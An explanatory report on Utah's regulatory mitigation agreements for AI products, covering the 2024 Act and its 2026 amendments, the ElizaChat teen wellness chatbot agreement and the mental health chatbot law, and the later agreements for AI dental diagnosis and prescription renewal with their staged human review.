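# Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements for artificial intelligence, from ElizaChat onward

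## What is a regulatory mitigation agreement, and how does a company get one?

A regulatory mitigation agreement is a temporary contract in which Utah relaxes how one of its rules applies to one company's artificial intelligence (AI) product. In return, the company accepts safeguards, regular reporting and limits on the product's use. The first company to sign one was ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. The state announced the agreement on 2 December 2024 in a release that TechBuzz News (2024) reprinted.

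The agreements address a problem in occupational licensing. Utah, like other states, reserves certain work, such as prescribing medicine or treating mental illness, for people who hold a licence. Legislators wrote those rules for humans, who can sit an exam and can lose the licence if they do the job badly. The law may forbid a company's software from doing some of this work, such as renewing prescriptions where the law requires a doctor. In other cases, the company may be unable to tell whether its software is allowed. Legislators who wrote therapy licensing laws before chatbots existed did not have to decide when a chatbot's advice to a teenager becomes therapy, and a company that guesses wrong risks penalties.

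S.B. 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), prevents a business that breaks consumer protection law from defending itself on the ground that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Anyone who uses generative AI to offer the services of a licensed occupation must still meet that occupation's requirements, even if they tell clients about the AI. But the bill also contains the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, which gives individual products a supervised way round such requirements. The Act created Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office), inside the state Department of Commerce, and the AI Learning Laboratory, the Office's programme for studying AI and testing AI products under agreement. Most people call the laboratory the sandbox.

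The agreements are meant to inform the state as well as help the company. When the Office opened to the public, its director, Zach Boyd, described them as a way to collect early data on how people use generative AI, according to StateScoop's *Utah opens AI policy office, learning lab*. The Office must report to a legislative committee before 30 November each year on what the laboratory has found and which laws the Office recommends changing.

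The head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign before the Office can grant relief and a test can go ahead, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signer is most often the head of the Division of Professional Licensing, the state regulator of licensed occupations. The Office and the agency head can adjust how a rule applies to one participant for a set time, but they cannot rewrite the rule.

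Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), as amended in 2026, every agreement must specify limits on how the company may use the product, the safeguards it will run, the relief it gets, any disclosures it owes consumers, and the reporting that lets the Office audit it. Before signing, the company has to satisfy the Office on five points:

- It has the technical expertise to develop the product and to use it, or supervise its use, responsibly.
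- It has enough money to meet its obligations during the test.
- The product offers potentially substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement.
- It has an effective plan to monitor and minimise those risks.
- The scale, scope and duration of the test suit the risks that an assessment has found.

*Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, states that a company must show that likely benefits outweigh the risks. The statute is less demanding. It requires the company to show only that potential benefits *may* outweigh the risks, which is much easier for a product that nobody has tried yet.

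### What the state can relax, and what stays in force

"Mitigation" covers several kinds of relief, and the Office negotiates the mix case by case.

The broadest form of mitigation is an exemption, which sets a rule aside for the product while the agreement lasts. Doctronic, a company with an AI tool for prescription renewals, has one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox*, the exemption freed the company from enforcement of professional licensing rules for one year so that the tool could decide on renewals of 192 low-risk drugs.

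A cure period is a set time in which a company may correct a violation before penalties can follow. The Office gives the example of 30 days. A company that discovers its app has stopped showing a required notice could restore the notice within that time and pay nothing. With reduced or capped fines, a company can still be penalised for a violation, but the amount is limited. An agreement might cap the company's total fines at $5,000, however many users the missing notice affected. A safe harbour protects a company if it acts as the agreement requires. If the agreement tells a company to pass every user who mentions suicide to a human, and the company does so, the state will not penalise it under the adjusted rule for handling the conversation that way.

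The law used to provide a less explicit basis for exemptions than for other forms of mitigation. The 2024 definition of regulatory mitigation listed restitution to users, cure periods, reduced fines and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. Exemptions depended on that last phrase and on a clause elsewhere in the Act about requirements that an agreement had "expressly waived or modified". Doctronic's agreement relied on this wording because it dates from October 2025. The next year, H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), made the basis more explicit by defining an agreement as letting a company use its AI "despite a law or rule" that might otherwise prevent it. The bill also removed restitution from the definition.

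A company must still follow any state law that its agreement does not expressly adjust, including health privacy law. An agreement cannot change federal law, and the Office says its agreements do not affect the US Food and Drug Administration's authority over medicines, medical devices and medical software. Patients keep their right to sue, including for malpractice. To protect that right in clinical tests, the Office bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their user terms and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves. The state accepts no liability for what a participant does, so an injured patient would have to seek compensation from the company and its clinicians.

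A safe harbour restrains the state regulators who signed the agreement. Patients can still go to court, and federal agencies can still enforce federal law. *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guide for applicants, can therefore list "safe harbors" among the benefits of taking part, while the Office's FAQ assures the public that an agreement is no "liability shield". Under the agreement with Legion Health, another company in the renewal tests, the Office says the state gives up certain licensing enforcement actions over AI-authorised renewals, but harmed patients keep their legal remedies.

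The Office words its guide too loosely, promising protection "against state law enforcement", which a company could take to include criminal prosecution. In the FAQ, the Office limits relief to "state administrative enforcement", meaning the penalties that agencies themselves impose. A company would be safer planning on the narrower reading. Neither document settles whether a malpractice court would count compliance with the agreement as evidence of reasonable care.

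### From first conversation to signature

When the Office proposed its rule for the programme, it said the application and annual fees would total no more than $800 and expected about ten businesses with 50 or more employees to pay them, according to the Utah State Bulletin's *Notices of Proposed Rules* (2024). The rule took effect on 9 July 2024, according to the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024). It allows the Office to reject an application for any lawful reason.

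The larger cost is the paperwork. The Office's guide, which it wrote for healthcare products, sets out eight steps:

1. The Office and the company have an informal conversation, which either may start. The company needs no documents yet.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages on its product, the relief it needs and the benefit to people in Utah. Office staff assess it against a published rubric.
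3. The two meet to discuss the short proposal, and the Office brings in the government agencies concerned.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, covering the product's clinical scope, its technical basis, the roll-out and the management of risk. Staff review it first and then send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience.
5. The Office and the company go through the reviewers' findings, and the Office may ask for a revised proposal.
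6. The company provides a demonstration or a test version, which Office staff try to make fail. It also hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy and, if the product uses generative AI, a list of the cases on which it ran its own tests.
7. The two sides negotiate the agreement and its two attachments. Schedule A sets out the relief; Schedule B is the extended proposal without its confidential parts.
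8. The parties sign. The guide mentions only the company and the Office at this point, but the agreement has no legal basis until the agency head signs as well.

The Office publishes the signed agreement with both schedules, so anyone can read what a company promised. Those promises may include safeguards the company has not built yet, because the Office does not require a yes to every question in its rubric and generally accepts a concrete commitment instead.

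According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Contact Us*, outside clinical reviewers are unpaid volunteers who get about a week to assess a proposal and stay anonymous unless they ask otherwise. In 2026 the Office also began taking clinical proposals to a working group of the Medical Licensing Board, which has raised concerns about how the prescribing tests are supervised.

### Reporting, audits and termination

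Once the product is in use, the company sends the Office a monthly data report on performance, safety and adverse events, and the two meet each month to decide whether the agreement needs adjusting. Each quarter, the company also sends a report interpreting the trends.

The Office also expects a public report or announcement each quarter that gives the current phase of the test, when it changed phase and the results that led to each change, and a general description of the cases in which a human reviewer overruled the AI. It should also compare how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. A 5 per cent rate of disagreement with the AI would be alarming if doctors almost never disagreed with each other on such cases, but not if they disagreed on one in ten.

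By the end of the eleventh month, the company must submit an annual report on safety, measured health benefits and lessons learned, along with any request for an extension or a change in the law. This deadline fits the statute, which requires a company to request an extension at least 30 days before its term ends. When deciding whether to grant one, the Office may consider how useful the company's participation has been to the laboratory, how much more there is to learn, and whether new AI legislation is coming.

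The Office must audit participants regularly while their agreements are in effect. It says these audits rely on the reporting each agreement requires, so much of the information comes from the company being audited, although the Office has committed to verifying the key figures.

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company has no property right to remain in the program. The ordinary rule then applies again. A company that breaks the law or its agreement can lose its place immediately and faces all the usual civil and criminal penalties.

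### What changed on 6 May 2026

Several of these rules are recent. H.B. 320 took effect on 6 May 2026 and altered the scheme as follows.

| | 2024 Act | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of agreement | Regulatory mitigation | Regulatory mitigation or joint interpretation |
| Who signs besides the company and the Office | Relevant state agencies | Heads of agencies, or of courts, public education bodies or local governments |
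| Way in | Admission to the laboratory, then an application for relief | A single application |
| Required contents | Scope limits, safeguards, relief | The same, plus any consumer disclosures and reporting for audits |
| Audits | Optional extra cybersecurity audits for higher-risk products | Regular audits of every participant |
| Longest term | 12 months and one 12-month extension (24 months) | 12 months and two 12-month extensions (36 months) |

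A joint interpretation agreement is for a company that is unsure whether it is breaking the law. It clarifies how a provision applies to the company's product, without necessarily waiving anything. The eligibility tests, audits and time limits are the same as for a mitigation agreement, which is a lot to take on for an answer to a legal question. The interpretation also expires when the agreement does.

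The Legislature also removed some requirements. The 2024 Act obliged participants to report any incident of consumer harm, privacy breach or unauthorised data use to the Office immediately. H.B. 320 repealed that section, so any such duty must now come from the individual agreement. The Legislature also removed the Office's duty to work out benchmarks with participants, though the Office says that it and the regulating agency still approve them. Agreements once had to limit the number and types of users and the places of use. They now "may include" those limits, though the Office still tells the public that every agreement specifies them.

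The Act is temporary. In 2024 lawmakers set it to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. S.B. 332, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), moved that date to 1 July 2027, and H.B. 320 left it unchanged. For now, some agreements may therefore be unable to run for the longer maximum term. An agreement that began in December 2024, when the state announced the first one, would reach 36 months in December 2027, five months after the Act is due to expire. The Act has no provision for agreements still running when it expires.

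## What did the ElizaChat agreement allow, and what followed?

ElizaChat is an app that schools can offer to teenagers for talking about relationships, emotions and personal goals. A student who is nervous about raising something with her mother can rehearse with the app playing the mother. BJ Watkins of the Cook Center for Human Connection, the non-profit that distributes the app, gave this example in The Record North Shore's *AI chat to support District 112 teens in pilot program*. Watkins said the aim was to get students out of the app and talking to people.

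ElizaChat is a start-up from Lehi, Utah. TechBuzz News (2024) reported that when the Office opened in July 2024, the company had recently raised $1.5 million and was the first to apply for regulatory mitigation.

### When a conversation becomes therapy

Utah requires a licence for the "practice of mental health therapy", but not for talking with a teenager about an argument with a friend. A conversation can drift from one into the other. A student who begins with exam stress may go on to describe weeks of panic attacks and ask what is wrong with her. If the app names a disorder and proposes a treatment, it is doing a therapist's job, but if it suggests a walk and slow breathing, it probably is not. Many replies would fall between the two, and the company cannot check each one in advance because the app generates them during the conversation.

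The state also did not know which chatbot activities should require a licence. Margaret Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, raised that question at the Office's opening, according to TechBuzz News. Later that year, in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report*, the Office told legislators that it was more concerned about companies whose products take on work that licensed humans do now than about those offering "general mental health support", because it was unclear how the former could operate legally.

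### The terms

The agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct a violation. This cure period applies when the app "may inadvertently engage" in conversations that count as therapy, according to the state's announcement in TechBuzz News. This is much narrower than permission to provide therapy. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the company would get no protection if it offered therapy on purpose.

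In return, ElizaChat accepted a set of duties, which the Office described in the announcement and in *ElizaChat*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot. The company must:

- start with trusted testers, including the Office itself, and add users gradually, through a phased rollout in participating school districts;
- obtain parental consent;
- tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI and what its limits are;
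- keep the app within set topics;
- check for signs of distress, and pass high-risk cases to a trusted adult immediately;
- connect a user with a licensed therapist if the app strays into a conversation that only a therapist could legally lead, and provide support to limit any effect on the user;
- protect and anonymise personal data;
- report regularly on performance, safety and outcomes, with the Office and the Division of Professional Licensing overseeing the pilot.

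Suppose a 15-year-old whose parents have consented opens the app to plan for a difficult week at school. She then writes that she has had panic attacks every day for a month and asks how to treat them. The topic limits should lead the app to suggest a professional, but it diagnoses her with panic disorder and sets her a course of treatment exercises. ElizaChat must then connect her with a licensed therapist and help her deal with any effects of the advice. It also has 30 days to correct the fault, perhaps by changing the app so that it refers such questions to a human. If ElizaChat meets that deadline, the state should not penalise it for the conversation. Otherwise, the Division of Professional Licensing can enforce the licensing rule as usual.

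If the student had written that she planned to hurt herself, the app would have had to alert a trusted adult immediately, regardless of the 30 days.

The announcement does not specify whether the 30 days start with the conversation or with the company's discovery of it. The difference could be large, because a student who found the advice helpful has no reason to report it, and the company might not notice the problem for weeks.

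ElizaChat must still obey consumer protection law. If it misled parents about what the app does, for instance, the state could act without waiting 30 days, because the cure period covers only conversations that become therapy.

### The rollout and its results

Dave Barney, ElizaChat's chief executive, says in the Office's *Testimonials* that the agreement freed the company to explore products "without fear of regulatory risk". That overstates the relief, since the company could still face penalties for a fault it did not correct. But a young company and its customers may well value having a month to fix a mistake. In notes attached to its 2024 report, the Office listed "a sense of safety for school districts to move forward" among the benefits of regulatory mitigation.

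ElizaChat and its new distributor, the Cook Center, then announced a partnership that would begin with a pilot in selected schools and later expand nationwide, according to the edCircuit press release *ElizaChat Partners with the Cook Center for Human Connection*. The two organisations promised supervision by human psychologists and therapists, and compliance with federal health and education privacy laws.

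The best-documented school pilot was outside Utah. North Shore School District 112 in Highland Park, Illinois, planned to offer the app from 1 May 2025 to students aged 13 and 14 who opted in. By 24 April, 10 of about 200 eligible students had signed up, The Record North Shore reported. Michael Lubelfeld, the superintendent, wanted students to have an alternative to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The app would keep most messages confidential, but if a student seemed to be in imminent danger, it could pass the conversation to school officials or the police and could tell the student it was doing so.

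Ten students are too few to show that an app is safe. If the app harmed one user in four, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that none of the ten would be harmed, and the harms that worry people most, such as a missed suicide risk, are far rarer than one in four. The Utah agreement gave ElizaChat no legal protection in Illinois.

Much less is known about use in Utah. The Office says the agreement authorises a rollout in participating school districts, but its page on the pilot does not name the districts or give a start date. According to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*, the Office's director, Zach Boyd, said in May 2025 that ElizaChat was sharing data with the state and communicating about safety and compliance. He said the Office had found this educational, but did not describe what the data showed.

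It is also unclear whether the agreement is still in force. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat* dates the signing to 2 December 2024. If the first term began at signing, the 12-month limit would have ended the agreement by December 2025 without an extension. In June 2026 the Office's page still described the pilot in the present tense. The Office may have extended the agreement or just not updated the page.

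Neither the Office nor ElizaChat appears to have published any outcome data, so the public cannot tell how many Utah students have used the app, how often it alerted an adult, how often a conversation became therapy, or whether the company ever needed the cure period. Utah Policy's news release *Utah Paves the Way in AI Governance* cites the "success" of companies like ElizaChat as evidence that the programme is effective, but it gives no figures, and signing an agreement does not show that teenagers are better off.

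### Utah's mental health chatbot law

H.B. 452, a law covering every company with a similar product, took effect on 7 May 2025, five months after the state announced the agreement. It regulates "mental health chatbots", which Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines by two conditions. The product must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. Also, either the company must present it as able to provide therapy or help with mental health conditions, or a reasonable person must believe that it can. The law does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations or only match people with human therapists.

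ElizaChat probably falls within it. The company's press release with the Cook Center calls the app "a clinically trained mental health coach", and a reasonable parent could take that to mean help with a mental health condition, even if the company says the app does not replace therapists.

A chatbot that meets the definition must disclose that it is an AI before a user first gets access, at the start of any conversation after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company must label any advertisement in a conversation and disclose who is paying for it. It may not use what someone types to choose or tailor advertisements, though it may promote the chatbot itself. A student who writes about sleeping badly should not see an advertisement for sleeping pills as a result. The chatbot can still recommend a particular licensed therapist.

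The company also may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, or share them with third parties. The exceptions are for health information that a healthcare provider requests with the user's consent, that a user wants sent to a health insurer, or that a contractor needs to make the chatbot work. None of them expressly covers emergencies, which could be a problem for an app that has to warn a school or the police about a student in danger. A school with a contract might fit the contractor exception, but the police would fit it less easily. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation.

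H.B. 452 addresses the licensing problem by offering an affirmative defence, which the accused company must prove and which defeats liability even if the accusation is true. The defence is open to a company that writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state, keeps records on matters such as the chatbot's underlying models and training data, and was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation. The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board's *Examples of State Regulation on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces the full bill.

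The policy must describe how the company involves licensed therapists in development, responds in real time to acute risks of physical harm, and puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit. It must describe tests to ensure that the chatbot poses "no greater risk" than therapy with a licensed human. MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* (2025) reports that Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, praised this standard because policymakers often demand perfection from AI. The comparison is sensible but hard to make, because a company would need to know how often human therapy harms people like its users, and the bill does not specify how to measure that.

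Unlike the agreement, the defence is permanent and open to any company, but the agreement may be more useful when an app malfunctions. Suppose ElizaChat files a policy under which the app refers every request for a diagnosis to a human, and the app then diagnoses the student with panic attacks. The company has broken its own policy, so it may lose the defence. Under the agreement, it would have had 30 days to correct the fault. The defence is more useful when an app works as planned but a regulator still considers its conversations to be therapy.

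The public also sees less than under an agreement, because companies do not have to publish the policies they file, as MultiState points out.

### How far ElizaChat shaped the law

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy played a large part in shaping H.B. 452. In *Policy Work*, the Office says its research and consultations "helped inform" the law, and its press release calls the bill the first to emerge from the laboratory's work on mental health. Utah Policy reports that the Office's recommendations "directly informed and became" the bill, which passed unanimously.

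The Office's 2024 proposals support a strong connection. They included limits on selling data and on advertising, a duty to disclose an app's purpose, and a safe harbour from the laws on unlicensed practice. All of these reached the final law in some form, but legislators changed the safe harbour considerably. The Office had suggested that it also protect companies from certain negligence claims. The enacted defence applies only to licensing cases, which is better for an injured user who wants to sue. But the Office had also suggested human oversight until a product was shown to be safe, and a third-party safety audit, and the law requires neither. A company must arrange regular, objective reviews, but these can be internal.

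ElizaChat's influence is harder to establish. Barney had hoped that working closely with the state would give the company a chance "to shape policy", and the company's application gave the Office a real example of the licensing problem. But the Office also surveyed licensed professionals, held a listening tour and ran focus groups. About 5 per cent of Utah therapists told the Office that AI had harmed a client.

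The timing makes it unlikely that results from the agreement shaped the law. By the end of 2024 the Office was already drafting legislation, while ElizaChat had only just signed and was due to begin with trusted testers. The Highland Park pilot was due to start six days before H.B. 452 took effect. ElizaChat may well have helped the Office understand the problem, but there is no public evidence that data from students using the app informed the law. The law also leaves Busse's question open, because it does not define which chatbot conversations require a licence.

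Illinois chose a stricter approach than Utah. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), its governor signed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025, which bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it and sets fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act defines therapy to include services to "improve" a person's mental health, so an app like the one in Highland Park might have to rely on an exception for self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy.

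## What do the later agreements allow, and how is each test staged?

ElizaChat's agreement gave the company time to correct mistakes. The later agreements go further and let companies use AI for work that Utah otherwise reserves for dentists, doctors and other licensed clinicians. By early December 2026 the state had announced six such agreements.

| Company | Signed or announced | Task | Rule relaxed | Status |
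|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentacor | May 2025 | Dental diagnosis from X-rays | Dentist's role in diagnosis | 12-month term over; no extension announced |
| Doctronic | Signed October 2025, announced January 2026 | Renewal of 192 medicines | Medical licensing and telehealth rules | 12-month term over; no extension announced |
| Legion Health | 2026 | Renewal of psychiatric medicines | Medical licensing | In its first 12 months |
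| Nolla Health | October 2026 | New acne prescriptions, and renewals | Medical licensing | Running until 5 October 2027 |
| August AI | October 2026 | Routine renewals | Medical licensing | Not begun by 8 October |
| Expect Fitness | October 2026 | Pelvic floor physical therapy | Physical therapy licensing | Not begun by 8 October |

For the three October agreements, the rule in the table is inferred from the task. The Utah Department of Commerce lists no further agreements among its AI news releases.

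Doctronic's term was due to end in late October 2026, and neither the company nor the state appears to have announced an extension. The contract let Doctronic request one extension of up to 12 months and required the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to decide before the first term ended. In its FAQ, the Office describes any continuation as a decision it still has to make. If the Office did not grant an extension, the exemption has lapsed and the Division of Professional Licensing can enforce the ordinary rules again.

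Two large healthcare providers, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, also signed contracts in October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes these as agreements "to test tools and report back". That could mean using AI under relaxed rules or evaluating other companies' products.

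The two health systems are more likely to be evaluating pilots than running their own. The state's announcement listed new pilots and "Third-Party Evaluators" separately, and *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) counted only three new pilots, which matches Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. The Office's FAQ also gives academic health organisations a role in checking the tests. Along with independent auditing firms, these organisations review records of the AI's decisions, with patients' identities removed, and try to make its safeguards fail. Neither health system appears to have received regulatory relief of its own.

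### Dental X-rays without a dentist

Dentacor sends dental hygienists to homeless shelters, recovery programmes and transitional housing. Supervision rules can limit how many patients such a mobile clinic treats, even for routine procedures, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Dentacor*. The agreement, which Government Technology dates to May 2025, tests whether hygienists with an AI tool can make certain diagnoses without involving a dentist (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026).

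The AI analyses the patient's X-ray, and the hygienist must reach the same diagnosis before acting on it. If the diagnoses differ, the case goes to a dentist. The agreement covers only specific conditions and procedures, and every patient must give informed consent.

This arrangement works best if the hygienist studies the X-ray before seeing the AI's answer, because someone who knows the software has found a cavity may be more inclined to see one too. The Office's summary does not specify the order.

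### What Doctronic's agreement sets aside

The Doctronic test covers only prescription renewals. It excludes the company's free AI health chatbot and its $39 video visits with human doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* is the signed contract, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The last signature is dated 24 October 2025, more than two months before the public announcement.

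As long as Doctronic keeps to the contract, the Division of Professional Licensing will not enforce certain rules:

- **Unlicensed practice.** The Division will not penalise Doctronic because an AI system without a licence authorises renewals.
- **Telehealth duties.** The AI has to meet most of the duties of a human who treats patients remotely, with some adjustments. It satisfies the duty to document a patient's history and symptoms by following the steps in Doctronic's proposal. It does not have to keep medical records and make them available to the patient.
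- **Professional discipline.** The Division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI-authorised renewal, provided that the clinician does not deal directly with the patient or with another healthcare provider.

The protection for named prescribers is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's FAQ. The Office tells the public that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched". Under Doctronic's contract, an injured patient could still sue that physician, but the Division has agreed not to discipline the physician for allowing their name to be used on the renewal.

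The contract requires Doctronic to cover any losses the state suffers because of its work, but no clause requires the company to insure itself against claims by patients. However, the Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that Doctronic needs malpractice insurance for its AI's clinical decisions, in line with the Office's general rule for clinical tests. The Office may have imposed this requirement separately, since the contract obliges Doctronic to follow any other safeguards the Office prescribes. Insurance matters to patients because the company might be unable to pay damages itself.

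The formulary lists 192 medicines by their generic names. Most treat common long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It also includes contraceptives and over-the-counter products such as ibuprofen and vitamin D. The contract excludes controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. Insulin, warfarin and lithium, which all need close monitoring, are also absent.

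Two blood thinners on the list, apixaban and rivaroxaban, can cause serious bleeding. A wrong refusal can also be dangerous, because a patient who stops taking a blood thinner may have a stroke. The Foundation for American Innovation called the listed drugs low-risk, but that description suits vitamin D better than the blood thinners. The Office has since removed two medicines from the list.

### One renewal, from patient to pharmacy

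Suppose a woman in rural Utah takes lisinopril for high blood pressure. Her prescription has run out and her doctor has no free appointments for weeks, so she asks Doctronic for a renewal. Before the AI handles her request, the company must tell her that she is talking to an AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the Office, and she must acknowledge this notice. The company may not sell her data or use it for advertising, even in anonymised form.

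In the first stage, which covers the first 250 patients, her request goes through these steps:

1. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification service. This makes it harder for someone to collect extra medicine by opening several accounts.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label. The AI checks that the name matches hers and reads the medicine and dose. If it cannot, it tells her that it is unable to help and gives her an email address for technical support.
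3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a US network for electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. If her doctor has since changed the dose, a clinician with a Utah licence takes over the case.
4. The AI asks how she takes the medicine, what it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines, recent changes in her health and any laboratory tests she should have had.
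5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot change the dose. If she mentions a new, persistent cough, which lisinopril can cause, it should pass the case to a doctor.
6. A doctor with a Utah licence reviews the AI's decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
7. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system, and either dispenses the medicine or refers the case to a Doctronic doctor.

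A patient can ask for a human doctor at any point. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician, in person or remotely.

In the second stage, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends an approved renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. Suppose a patient taking lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, tells the AI that she is pregnant, and it fails to act on this. In the first stage, the reviewing doctor could stop the renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but in the second, the pharmacist is the only human who routinely sees it before she gets the pills, and may not know about the pregnancy. The contract sets no deadline for the doctor's later review, so she could take the pills for some time before anyone noticed.

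In the third stage, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. They also analyse escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

The contract requires Doctronic to measure its concordance rate, the share of cases in which the reviewing doctor agrees with the AI, but sets no minimum rate for moving from one stage to the next. Doctronic must also track how many requests the AI approves, how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault and, from the second stage, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor. The Office has since revised the conditions for entering the second stage, and Doctronic needs its approval to move to that stage.

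The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promoted Doctronic as "the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills". About three months after the launch, the test was still in its first stage, in which the AI proposed renewals and a licensed practitioner had to authorise each one, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

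### Psychiatric medicines and stricter thresholds

Legion Health's agreement also covers only renewals, but for a narrower group of medicines. The company's AI may renew psychiatric medicines that patients take long term, such as common antidepressants. It may not renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics, and it cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy justifies the test by citing a shortage of mental health providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate care.

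The agreement also requires the AI to hand the patient to a human clinician at any of five "hard stops": suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania, pregnancy or a request for human review. The Office says the handover is immediate. But according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, urgent reviews are supposed to reach a provider's queue within "24 business hours". If that excludes weekends, a patient who reports suicidal thoughts on a Friday evening could wait until Monday or later to join the queue.

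Unlike Doctronic's original contract, Legion's agreement sets numerical thresholds. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before anything goes to the pharmacy, and the rate of agreement with the AI must exceed 98 per cent, which allows at most four disagreements. Doctors then review the next 1,000 requests after the AI has acted, and the rate must exceed 99 per cent, which allows at most nine. After that, doctors check a random sample each month.

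The first threshold is less demanding than it looks, because 250 cases is a small sample. An AI that doctors would disagree with on 3 per cent of all requests would still have about a 13 per cent chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second threshold, where doctors would probably disagree with it about 30 times, but by then patients would already have received the disputed medicines.

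August AI, which makes a health companion app, will also authorise routine renewals. It had not begun doing so by 8 October, when ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described the new tests.

### From renewing a treatment to starting one

The Office calls the agreements with Nolla Health and Expect Fitness "care pathway" pilots. In a renewal pilot, a clinician has already examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chosen a medicine and dose, and the AI has to judge whether continuing that treatment is safe. In a care pathway pilot, the AI assesses a new problem and recommends a treatment, so it can make an error earlier in the process. For example, it might mistake another skin condition for acne, and there would be no previous prescription to check its assessment against.

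Zach Boyd, the Office's director, had suggested moving in this direction months earlier. In March 2026 he cited diagnosing pink eye and urinary tract infections as examples of work routine enough for AI to do safely, according to Managed Healthcare Executive.

Nolla Health's app, Nolla Derm, is for adults with mild or moderate acne. The AI assesses photographs of the patient's face and structured medical information, then chooses from treatments approved in advance. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month.

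The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy allows the app to prescribe only medicines applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The app may not prescribe oral medicines, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must block or escalate requests from anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has organ damage or another condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Patients can request a free remote consultation with a human doctor at any hour.

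Published accounts of the review stages differ:

| Stage | The Office's FAQ | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|
| First | Two independent doctors approve every prescription | One doctor approves every prescription, for up to 100 patients |
| Second | Weekly review after the AI has acted | Daily review after the AI has acted, covering 500 patients |
| Third | Monthly review of at least 10 per cent | Weekly review of a sample |

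The Office describes care pathway pilots in general, which may explain why Nolla's intervals are shorter in the other account. It does not explain why the number of doctors differs. A second doctor makes the first stage safer for patients and shows how often doctors disagree about the same case.

The Office says that to leave the first stage, an AI must reach a concordance rate of at least 95 per cent and miss no hard stops "across hundreds of cases". If Nolla's first stage has only 100 patients, it could not produce hundreds of cases unless many patients needed more than one prescription.

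The 95 per cent threshold is lower than Legion's, even though starting a treatment is a bigger decision than renewing one. The lower threshold is partly justified, because two competent dermatologists might choose different creams for the same patient, and a poor choice of cream will usually do less harm than a mistake with a psychiatric medicine. But Nolla may meet it easily. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the company said clinicians already agreed with more than 96 per cent of its AI's recommendations in real cases.

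A severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure must be reported to state regulators within 24 hours. Any of these also suspends the AI's independent prescribing, and doctors go back to reviewing every case.

Starting treatment also raises questions that Utah cannot settle. In the same article, Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review before patients use it, and whether federal law allows an AI to prescribe at all.

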